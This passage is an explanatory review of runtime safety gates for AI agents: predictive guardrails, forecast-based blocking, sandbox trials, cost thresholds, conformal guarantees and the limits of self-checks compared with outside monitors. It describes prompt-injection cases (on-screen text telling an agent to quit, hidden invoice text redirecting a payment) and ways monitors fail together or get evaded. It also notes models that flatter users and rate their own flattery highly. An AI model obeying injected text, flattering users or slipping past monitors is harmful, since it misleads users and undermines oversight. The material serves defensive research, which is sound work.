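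### How a predictive guardrail works

A predictive guardrail applies the same idea to software agents. It uses a world model, which predicts the state that will follow from an action. For these agents, the world model is usually a language model that describes the outcome in words. A typical guardrail works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command or a mouse click.
2. The world model forecasts what the action will do.
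3. The guardrail compares the forecast with a set of safety rules and works out a risk score.
4. If the score is low enough, the gate lets the action run. Otherwise it returns the action to the agent with an explanation.
5. The agent proposes a revised action, and the process starts again from step 2.

The guardrail has to check every revision because a revision can introduce a new problem. Nothing changes in the real system until an action passes, so the agent may propose several actions for each one it takes. The developer has to limit the number of attempts and decide what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

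A reactive guardrail, by contrast, judges an action only from the current state. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this can miss. An agent setting up a programming project needs a different version of Python and proposes to change the one the whole computer uses. The change would solve the immediate problem, but other important software depends on the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system.

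### SafePred

SafePred is a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. For each candidate action a, the world model W receives the current screen in text form (s), the user's task (I), the safety rules (P), the agent's most recent steps (T) and its current plan (p). It returns two forecasts:

(ŝ, ẑ) = W(s, a, I, P, T, p)

The short-term forecast, ŝ, describes what will change on the screen. The long-term forecast, ẑ, describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it will block a later step or do something irreversible. SafePred doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because the predicted screens would drift from the real ones.

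The world model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, V, and a fixed function turns the list into a risk score:

r = φ(V)

The agent can take the action if its risk score r is no higher than a threshold τ. If every candidate scores above τ, the world model generates advice on what would go wrong and what to do instead, and the agent revises both its action and its plan. In one example, an attacker had put text on the screen telling the agent to stop work, and the agent was about to give up. The world model predicted that the task would remain unfinished and gave the action a risk score of 0.8. Its advice was to ignore the text and keep indenting the lines of code the user had asked about.

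In the main experiments, GPT-4o was the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the world model, so the guardrail was an outside monitor. The same design becomes a self-check if the agent's own model makes the forecasts. The researchers used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and a second test set, WASP, in which attackers hide instructions on web pages. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback.

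| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, and the agent completed more tasks while breaking fewer rules. But most of the gains came from preventing immediate harm, which a reactive guardrail can also catch. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk, such as insecure code that causes trouble only later. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred.

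The paper gives SafePred a task-completion score of 35.0% on these 44 tasks. That is the same as its overall score, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 produces it. Judging by the other figures, the agent completed 35 tasks in total and 24 of the 56 with short-term risk, which leaves 11 of 44, or 25%, one more than the unguarded agent completed. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is therefore limited to three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests focus on immediate violations and represent delayed harm poorly.

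SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens per task on OS-Harm, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and roughly tripled the time taken.

### Training a guard to look ahead

SafePred prompts a general-purpose model to make its forecasts. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guard, Vanguard, to summarize what is likely to happen, then use that summary and the steps so far to decide whether the agent should continue. In one example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The update would break a lighting tool that the agent set up earlier on the same machine, so Vanguard has to connect this action with the earlier task.

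Training rewards a summary for matching what happened next and for helping the guard reach the right verdict. With only the first reward, the guarded agent completed 35% of harmless tasks on one test set, compared with 68% with both rewards.

Across four test sets, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7% of cases with Vanguard, 23% on average with six other defences, and 40% with no defence. On three of the sets, removing the forecast while the guard was in use raised the rate from 7% to 12%. Some of that rise may come from removing an input the guard had learned to expect, but a guard trained without forecasting did even worse, at 15%, so the forecasts seem to have helped. They helped much less early in a run, since the rate was 28% when the guard could read only the first quarter.

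### Optional and binding forecasts

These studies measured how well a whole guardrail works. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether the forecasts are accurate and whether agents use them. In the main experiments, the guardrail ran before the action took effect and was a self-check, because the same model acted as both agent and world model.

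The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a binding gate checked the agent's actions, blocked those with a high predicted risk, and checked each revision.

HarnessAudit tests agents on digital workflows with limits on the tools, files and information they may use. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, falls when an agent crosses those limits. Its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

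| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

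The binding gate improved safety for all four models here but lowered completion for three of them. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, gained 5.78 points in safety and lost 4.66 in completion. The safety results are more favorable than the paper's title suggests. Gemini's safety gain of 2.7 points may be partly chance, since Qwen's three baseline scores without forecasts varied by almost as much, from 76.8 to 78.8.

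The results were worse on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. With the binding gate, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. Small differences on this test mean little, so Terra's fall of 1.5 points under the binding gate cannot be interpreted. Terra's share was 22.0% when optional forecasts were available and 27.5% when they were not, even though it never requested one.

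When agents could choose whether to ask for a forecast, they did so in 25% to 47% of the workflow runs, depending on the model. They then changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the change did not necessarily correct the problem. The recorded rate at which an unsafe action became safe was between 0% and 20%.

The binding gate raised Qwen's safety score more when Qwen made its own forecasts (8.3 points) than when Gemini (2.7) or DeepSeek (3.7) made them.

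The binding gate also increased average token use per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many) on the workflows and by a factor of 3.2 on the household tasks. The extra tokens came from the forecasts, repeated copies of the history and rules, and the agent's revisions.

### Predicting risk several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves on recorded runs. They gave seven models the history up to a candidate action and asked whether that action would break a rule. They then asked the same question about each following action, up to six actions on the workflows and three on the household tasks.

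For several models, recall fell after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly high. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If five of every 100 actions break a rule, a world model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. Recall recovered at later steps for some models, and it stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate the environments that agents work in.

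The test is harder in one respect than the job a gate has to do, because the world model had to predict the agent's later choices as well as the effects of its actions. The correct answer for the third action depends on what the agent did third, which may have been a new mistake unrelated to the candidate. Poor recall at longer distances therefore doesn't prove that these models cannot trace the delayed effects of a single action, but it is still a good reason not to treat one favourable forecast as clearance for the rest of a task.

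### What happens when the forecasts are reversed

If a guardrail works because its forecasts are informative, corrupting the forecasts should make it less safe. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering what the binding gate and the agent received. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text. In another, they reversed the forecast, so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones safe. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows.

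| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts produced the highest safety score and almost no completed work. With Gemini, the safety score was a perfect 100 and the completion score was 4.7. This is probably because most actions an agent proposes are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break a rule.

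A developer who compared only safety scores would choose the reversed gate. Reporting task completion alongside safety exposes the problem, but counting the tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule is better. SafePred's results on OS-Harm show that this measure can change a ranking. Adding a general safety warning to the agent's prompt raised rule-following from 87% to 95% but lowered the share of tasks completed within the rules from 22% to 15%. With SafePred, that share was 34%.

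Zhao and colleagues somewhat overstate the result with unrelated text when they also take it as evidence that agents do not base their decisions on what the forecasts contain, because the gate still had the original verdict on whether the action was risky. The result suggests that Qwen's gain in safety came from the verdict and did not need the explanation. The explanation probably helped the agent find an acceptable alternative, since completion fell by more than ten points without it. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

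The records of individual runs contain clearer examples of agents using forecasts badly. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast put the risk at zero. The agent treated the absence of a warning as confirmation and filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this, and the world model's feedback was to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

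Checking every revision therefore has a weakness, because it gives a harmful action several chances to pass. Suppose the world model misses a certain danger 20% of the time and the agent proposes the same action four times. If the errors are independent, the probability that the action passes at least once is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

A gate could reduce this risk by remembering why it blocked an action and requiring evidence that the specific danger has gone.

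### Following the consequences through a database

In the database case, the agent has to follow the hidden rule from the deleted accounts to their invoices to make a useful forecast. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) starts with a similar example, in which an agent changes a database as the user asked, but the change silently removes a rule that links records in different tables and that other services depend on.

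Madapathi tests whether such forecasts improve when the world model has a causal structure. A model of this kind divides the system into variables and records which ones directly affect which others. Each variable z_i has its own equation:

z_i(t+1) = f_i(direct causes of z_i at time t) + noise

An action overrides the equation for one variable and sets its value directly. The effects then spread to other variables through their own equations. For the database, the chain of causes could be

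accounts → invoices → reported revenue

Suppose each of the 200 duplicate accounts has three invoices worth $500 each. In the first step, the command deletes the accounts. An invoice exists only as long as its account does, so 600 invoices disappear in the second step. In the third step, reported revenue falls by $300,000. If a safety rule forbids deleting financial records, the guardrail can reject the command because of the second step, even though the first looks like exactly what the user wanted.

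Madapathi's planner simulates several candidates for three steps each and discards any that breaks a safety rule at any step. It then picks the remaining candidate that best serves the goal, or defers if none remain. A better candidate here would move the invoices to the accounts that the company is keeping before deleting the duplicates. Without the link between accounts and invoices, the same model would predict that no invoices disappear, and both candidates would pass.

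### When causal structure helps

Madapathi compared world models on seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables, in which the true effects of every action were known. The safety rule always concerned a variable that other variables could affect, so the planner had to predict indirect effects. The score adjusts for the difficulty of each system:

excess violations = (v − v_ideal) / (v_none − v_ideal)

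Here v is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, v_ideal is the rate for a planner that knows the true equations, and v_none is the rate for one that assumes actions change nothing. In one system, these rates were 7.6%, 3.7% and 37.7%, which gives a score of about 0.11 (lower is better).

| World model | 10 variables, one changed | 10 variables, two changed | 20 variables, one changed | 20 variables, two changed |
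|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal structure on the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal structure on variables the model invented | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Causal structure helped most when an action changed two variables at once, which never happened in the training data. A model with one equation per variable can combine effects it learned separately. The advantage of causal structure also tended to be larger in the bigger systems, although there were only two of those. For single changes in the smaller systems, the difference from the best alternative could easily be due to chance.

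The same structure was harmful when the model had to learn its own internal variables. An action on the third real variable then changed the third internal variable, but nothing in training ensured that the two corresponded. This would be like simulating the deletion of database accounts by changing a number that only partly represents accounts.

Some of the benefit doesn't require a causal model. The models without causal structure made fewer unsafe choices when the software set the changed variables to their correct values and left them to predict only the indirect effects. A developer who knows exactly what a command changes can supply that information to any world model.

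An earlier version of the study claimed a 36-fold improvement in safety. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned no links and that the task tested only direct effects. A guardrail could pass such a test and still fail in the database case, where the indirect effects are harder to predict than the loss of the accounts.

Databases should suit this approach because they have clear variables, and their configuration usually lists the links between tables. An agent could read those links instead of learning them from examples. But Madapathi's experiments used no language models or real databases. They also did not test immediate effects. The artificial effects took at least one step to spread, while a real database can delete the invoices within the same command.

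### When a forecast is wrong

A binding gate can let a harmful action through because the world model's prediction rests on a false assumption about the real system. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that clears old files from a project folder. The script finds the folder through a setting that exists on a popular service for building software. The world model predicts the result as if the setting also existed on the agent's machine. It doesn't, so the script deletes essential system files instead.

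The world models in this study also tended to predict that commands would succeed, even when the commands failed. This bias is a problem for a guardrail, which is meant to catch the exceptions.

The database case could go wrong in the same way. Many databases block the deletion of a record that other records depend on, unless an engineer has configured them differently. A world model that relied on typical behaviour might predict that the command would at worst produce an error. A sensible guardrail would check the actual configuration before predicting the result.

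### Forecasting or trying it in a sandbox

Running the action in a sandbox avoids many wrong assumptions, because the copy responds as the real system would. In the database case, the agent could copy the database and its configuration, run the command there, and count the records in every table before and after. The counts would show 200 fewer accounts and 600 fewer invoices, even if nobody knew about the hidden rule beforehand. But if the agent counted only the accounts, it would conclude that the command had worked as intended, even with a perfect copy.

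In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the sandbox gave better results than forecasts for only one of three models, Gemini. Its safety score was 82.4 with the sandbox and 72.2 with normal forecasts, and its task completion was also slightly higher. Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower on safety with the sandbox. All three models still committed violations. Each trial tested one action against the available safety checks, so it could not ensure that later actions would be safe or that the checks covered every rule.

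A sandbox also shows only what happens during the trial, while a forecast can cover effects that might appear months later. The table compares the two for several possible effects of the database command.

| Possible effect | Forecast | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The database deletes linked invoices | Reliable only if the world model has the configuration | Visible if the copy has the same configuration |
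| The command slows the live system for hours | Unreliable, since run time is hard to predict | Visible only if the copy is as large and as busy |
| The system emails every deleted customer | Possible if the input includes the email rule | Visible if the copy records messages without sending them |
| Next month's accounts are wrong | Possible, but as an informed guess | Visible only if the trial also runs the monthly report |

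The two methods work well together because an agent can use a forecast to decide what to look for, such as missing invoices or unexpected emails, and then run a trial to see whether it happens. Forecasting is more important where the environment is impractical to copy. A company may be unable to reproduce a large live system or unwilling to copy its customers' data, and a household robot cannot copy the kitchen it works in.

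Forecasts and trials both miss some effects. If two programs update the same record at almost the same time, the result can depend on which finishes first, and a single forecast or trial shows only one of the possible orders. The live system can also change in the few seconds between the check and the action, for example if a customer pays an invoice or another company's service stops responding.

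Other effects depend on facts that are in neither the world model's input nor the copy. For example, two accounts with the same name and address might belong to a father and son. An agent that mistook them for duplicates could move the invoices correctly, delete one account and pass every check, but still have merged two customers into one.

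## When should a check stop a response, and what should happen then?

Probes, reviews and forecasts all leave some doubt, so a gate usually has to rely on a probability of harm. The probability needed to stop a response depends on how bad it would be to block a harmless response compared with letting a harmful one through.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that sending a harmful response costs H, withholding a harmless one costs C, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of harm is p, sending has an expected cost of pH and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Withholding is better when

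pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (H + C)

If a harmful response does 99 times as much harm as a needless refusal, H = 99C and the threshold is C/100C, or 1%. The gate should stop a response even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is probably legitimate. The threshold can differ from case to case, because a bank loses more on a larger fraudulent payment and some medicines are more dangerous to stop than others.

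The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a check is calibrated, about 3% of the responses it rates at 3% are harmful. Suppose instead that it rates a group of responses at 0.5% when 3% of them are harmful. The gate sends them, and the average loss is 0.03 × 99C, or about 3C, per response. Withholding them would have led to an average loss of 0.97C. A check can have a high AUROC and still be miscalibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

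Probes are especially likely to need correction, since developers often train them on a much larger share of harmful examples than users produce. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the output. For a check trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, it reduces to

p′ = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − b))

where p is the check's output and b is the real share of harmful responses. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, an output of 0.9 means a real probability of only about 0.09%. The output has to exceed 0.99 before the real probability passes 1%. The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that harmful responses in use resemble those in training. For scores that rank cases well but are wrong as probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

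### Can the model apply the threshold itself?

A developer could write the threshold into the prompt and leave the decision to the model. Tests of this approach concern wrong answers, not harmful ones, but the results are discouraging. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of four small open models to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

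The 91% alone makes these models look more careful than they were. Larger models do respond at least somewhat to the threshold. Moon cites an earlier study in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the penalty for errors made abstaining the better choice, and that telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

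It is therefore safer for ordinary software to apply the threshold, as in the decision rule that Cao and colleagues fitted to models' ratings. To do this, the software needs a probability. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, some of which had the correct answer removed, and most models still picked one of the remaining wrong answers. Some models returned probabilities, so a user could choose how cautious those models should be. The ordinary language models returned only a decision, so their balance of errors was fixed.

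An external threshold can also fail on new material. Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set at 75%, where it did worse than giving the models the "I abstain" line.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system writes a million responses, of which 100 are harmful. A check with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% flags 90 of the harmful responses and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 590 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

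The system can send the flagged responses to a second check, as the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does. If the second check has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will on average flag 85.5 of the 90 harmful responses and 25 of the 500 harmless ones again.

| Gate | Harmful responses stopped | Harmless responses stopped | Flags that are right | Cost of mistakes if H = 99C |
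|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 9,900C |
| One check | 90 | 500 | 15% | 1,490C |
| Two checks | 85.5 | 25 | 77% | 1,460C |

The extra check makes the flags much more reliable but reduces the total loss by only 2%. It releases about 480 responses, of which 4.5 (0.94%) are harmful. This is just below the 1% threshold, so releasing them is only slightly better than stopping them. If a harmful response were 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the single check would be better, even though 85% of its flags are wrong. If it were ten times as bad, adding the second check would cut the total loss from 600C to 170C.

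These figures assume the two checks are independent. If both react to the same technical vocabulary, the second might confirm half of the false alarms instead of 5%, and then only about 25% of the final flags would be right.

### What to do with a flagged response

Besides sending or refusing a response, a gate can ask the user a question. Suppose that asking is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal and always reveals whether the response is harmful. With H = 99C, sending is then best when the probability of harm is below about 0.1%, refusing is best above 90%, and asking is best in between. Real questions are less conclusive, but the example shows why a gate that can only send or refuse will often refuse too much.

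| Option | When it works best | Medicine case | Database case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | The check has identified a specific fault | Mention the danger and suggest calling the doctor | Move the invoices to the remaining accounts first |
| Generate again | The fault arose by chance | Helps if many of the possible replies include a warning | A new command would probably delete the invoices too |
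| Answer or act in part | The harmful part is separate from the rest | Deleting the praise would not supply the warning | List the duplicates without deleting them |
| Ask the user | The user knows the missing fact | Ask which medicine it is | Ask whether the invoices should go too |
| Wait for a person | The harm would be permanent and the task can wait | The user may stop the medicine in the meantime | Someone responsible for the accounts decides |
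| Refuse | No safe version exists | The user gets no warning | The duplicates remain and nothing is lost |

If someone can easily undo an action, H is lower and the gate can let more through, provided that the system keeps a record and tells the user how to reverse the action. Before an irreversible action, the system should wait for the check to finish and should not treat the user's silence as approval. Sometimes the system can make an action reversible. In the database case, the agent could mark the 200 accounts as inactive for a month, so that a mistake would cause some inconvenience rather than the loss of 600 invoices.

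Refusing is the safe default in the database case but not in the medicine case. In the invented forecast used earlier, the user was more likely to stop the medicine after no reply than after a friendly warning. This contradicts the threshold rule's assumption that withholding a harmful response does no harm. The gate should therefore trigger a revision that includes the warning and a question about which medicine it is, and then check the new draft.

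In a tool call, acting in part can mean correcting a single argument. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an invoice whose hidden text redirects the payment to an attacker's account. The paper's gate checks each argument separately and can keep the amount while restoring a trusted account number. If no trusted value exists, it can hand the decision to someone else.

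*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model trained to choose what happens after a check flags a problem. The model can ask the user to confirm, tell the agent to reconsider, or abort the task. On 150 harmful phone tasks, the full system handled 79.8% correctly, compared with 44.4% for the same agent without the system. When fixed rules replaced the model, the system did much worse and exceeded its risk limit at every threshold tested.

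But the system did not reduce the share of harmful actions, which was 4.37% with it and 3.58% without it. On another test set, it flagged 76.5% of the harmful cases and 53.9% of the harmless ones. Choosing a suitable response to each flag is valuable, but it doesn't make up for flagging the wrong cases.

### Holding back the answer or cutting it off

Developers of a chatbot also have to decide how much of an answer to show before the check is complete. Suppose a reply has 600 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and checking the full text takes one second. If the system holds back the whole reply, the user waits 13 seconds for the first word. If it holds back only the latest 20 tokens, as in the earlier example of Self-Sanitize, the wait is 0.4 seconds, but the user may see part of a harmful reply before the check flags it.

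Every user waits for the check, although it stops very few replies. If a 13-second wait is even a thousandth as bad as a needless refusal, the waiting adds up to 1,000C over a million replies, about two thirds of the total for the single check's mistakes in the table above. A system could reduce the waiting by holding back full replies only when a check of the prompt suggests a risk. If that happened in 5% of conversations, the waiting would add up to 50C.

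Cutting off a reply works when the system can recognise each harmful passage as it appears and the first few words do little damage. It suits long instructions for making a weapon better than a single sentence that reveals someone's address. It does not suit the medicine case, because the system can't be sure the warning is missing until the reply ends. Tool calls rarely need to be cut off partway, because nobody reads a command as the model writes it. The system can hold back the whole command until it has been checked, which adds only the time the check takes. This delay can still be long if the check involves a forecast, because the forecasts in the previous section used many tokens.

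### What a statistical guarantee covers

The threshold rule minimises expected loss but does not limit how often the model makes mistakes. Selective prediction limits mistakes by letting the model decline the cases it is least sure of. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes how to set the threshold. The method sorts labelled examples that the model has not trained on by the model's confidence. It then searches for a low threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate is still within the target. An image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures met a 1% target by answering about 79% of them. The chance that an unlucky sample produces a threshold that misses the target is at most 0.1%. The guarantee holds even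 if the confidence score is poor, but the model then has to decline more often.

Even a perfect score cannot avoid some refusals. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the error rate is μ and the target is α, the model has to decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases. A model with 24% errors and a target of 10% must therefore decline at least 15.6%.

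Conformal risk control is a related method that limits an average loss. Feng and colleagues apply it to actions. They collect n labelled actions and count how many are both harmful and below a given risk threshold, so that the gate would have allowed them. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(number of harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the gate may let through at most nine harmful ones. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next action is harmful and gets through.

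The guarantee limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues describe a limit of 1% as ensuring that no more than 1% of the actions the agent carries out are harmful, but if the gate allows only half of the proposed actions, that share could be 2%.

Rare harm creates a bigger problem. In the example with a million responses, only 0.01% are harmful, so a gate that never stopped anything would meet a 1% limit. Guaranteeing that the gate misses at most a tenth of the harm would require a limit of 0.001%. The formula cannot guarantee a limit below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled responses, so this would take at least 99,999 of them. Developers can instead calibrate on harmful cases alone and limit the share of those cases that the gate misses. This guarantees a minimum recall, regardless of how common harm is.

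An average can also hide concentrated harm. In Rahman and colleagues' data, arguments that determine where an action goes, such as a payment account, made up about 12% of all arguments. A 1% limit across all arguments could therefore permit violations in about 8% of those destination arguments. On one test set, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within a 10% limit, yet the gate let through every destination that an attacker had changed. Setting a separate limit for each type of argument solves this, but passwords and other credentials were too rare in the data to set a limit near 1% for them.

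### Why the guarantee lapses

These guarantees hold if the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. They don't cover a new type of user, an updated model or an attacker who has studied the gate. When Kotte applied thresholds to new datasets on which the models' error rate was above the target, the results missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help in these transfers, though it did when conditions changed gradually. Such adjustment also requires someone to find out whether each answer was right, which is often impossible when the harm happens after the conversation.

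*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods on mathematics problems whose mix changed over time, with an error limit of 5%. Ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the limit in all ten runs under two kinds of change, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The paper's method, designed to remain valid throughout a sequence of decisions, stayed within the limit in every run. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives different weights to the labelled cases, and Feng and colleagues propose doing this when the mix of phone apps people use changes. Weighting helps only if the developer can tell how conditions have changed, which an adaptive attacker has good reason to hide.

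The standard guarantee also assumes that allowing more responses can never reduce harm. This assumption fails in the medicine case, because withholding a reply can leave the user worse off. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the method is stable, meaning roughly that no single labelled case changes the result much.

### A proposed switch from fast to slow processing

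Some proposals use a check's result to decide how much more thinking a response needs. Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*, propose a "metacognitive state vector", a list of five scores from 0 to 100:

- **Emotional response:** how emotionally charged the material is.
- **Correctness evaluation:** how confident the model is that its response is logical, accurate and appropriate.
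- **Experiential matching:** how familiar the situation is.
- **Conflicting information:** how far the response or its sources contradict each other.
- **Problem importance:** how serious, urgent and far-reaching the consequences could be.

Each score is a weighted sum of simpler ratings. If the scores cross set thresholds, the system switches from fast processing, in which one or more models answer directly, to slow processing, in which several models take turns as expert, critic, evaluator and synthesiser. In the medicine case, a high importance score could trigger slow processing even if the model's confidence in its cheerful draft is also high. This is an advantage over a gate based on confidence alone, but only if the importance rating reflects the danger.

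Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026) built a first version with the small open model Llama 3.2 (*Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*). The models rate themselves on all five scores. The published demonstration used three questions. The system answered "What is the capital of California?" quickly, and switched to slow processing to explain a mathematical algorithm and to discuss whether people use only 10% of their brains. The demonstration shows that the software can switch, but the researchers did not measure whether the scores were accurate or whether switching improved the answers. In *Giving AI the ability to monitor its own thought process*, republished by Live Science, Sethi describes extensive testing as the next phase.

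A useful test would compare the vector with a single confidence score and with a system that always uses slow processing, and would measure the computation each one needs. Cao and colleagues' experiment made a similar comparison, and it suggests that a simple rule based on two ratings can do well. The five scores would have to do better than that rule to justify the additional ratings.

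## What does a self-check miss, and what do outside monitors add?

The calculation for two checks in the previous section assumed that they make mistakes independently, which is often wrong when a system checks itself. One fault can produce a harmful response and also stop the check from noticing it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit will both stop working in a power cut, however reliable each one is.

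A self-check can share its weights, its context or its goals with the behaviour it examines. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that, for layered safety measures in general, having several is no safer than having one if they all fail under the same conditions. An outside monitor removes some of the shared causes of failure, depending on its design. A model from another company has different weights, but if it reads the same forged document as the agent, the forgery can mislead both.

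### Five cases that a self-check can miss

In the simplest case, a self-check misses a harm because the system doesn't recognise it. In the database case, neither the agent nor an unrelated model could tell from the command alone that invoices would be lost. The check needs the database's configuration, and it matters much less which model reads it.

A system can also miss errors that it has enough information to find. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes open models that stated their confidence while reasoning about mathematics. For Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters, this confidence distinguished faulty steps from sound ones no better than chance. But when the researchers inserted words expressing uncertainty, the models changed what they wrote next, so they could use a warning that they had failed to produce. These models are small, and Cao and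 colleagues collected much more informative ratings from stronger ones.

In the second case, the system understands the harm in general but holds a false belief about its own situation. An agent that believes it is working on a test copy of a database has no reason to hesitate over a deletion, and it will see no problem when it reviews the command because it still holds that belief. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports an experiment that created an extreme version of this by altering the activations of open models so that they misidentified what the user had asked for. The false belief corrupted the models' answers, reasoning and accounts of the request together, and telling them to reread the request rarely helped.

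Hostile input can mislead the agent and the check at once. If a web page contains hidden instructions, a reviewer with that page in its context will read them too. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied monitors that approve payments and notes that three judges reading the same invoice email amount to one monitor. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. No rule for combining the language-model monitors withstood every attack in the study. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment details, whose result doesn't depend on persuasive text, solved this for the attacks tested.

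Training can also give the behaviour and the check the same wrong aim. A model rewarded for pleasing users might congratulate the user in the medicine case and then rate its own reply highly for being supportive. Running the check in a fresh context would not remove this preference, because it comes from the weights. Using a different model might not help either, since the preference models that favoured excessive agreement were separate from the models they judged and had the same fault. A check against medical guidance would be more independent than another model's opinion of the reply.

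Finally, some harm arises only across many responses. Suppose a chatbot's slightly encouraging tone makes users 0.1 percentage points more likely to stop a medicine. No check on a single reply could reliably detect such a small effect, but over ten million such conversations, 10,000 more people would stop. An agent can also split a harmful task into commands that each look harmless, and a check that examines one response at a time cannot assess their combined effect.

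### A false belief that lasted for hours

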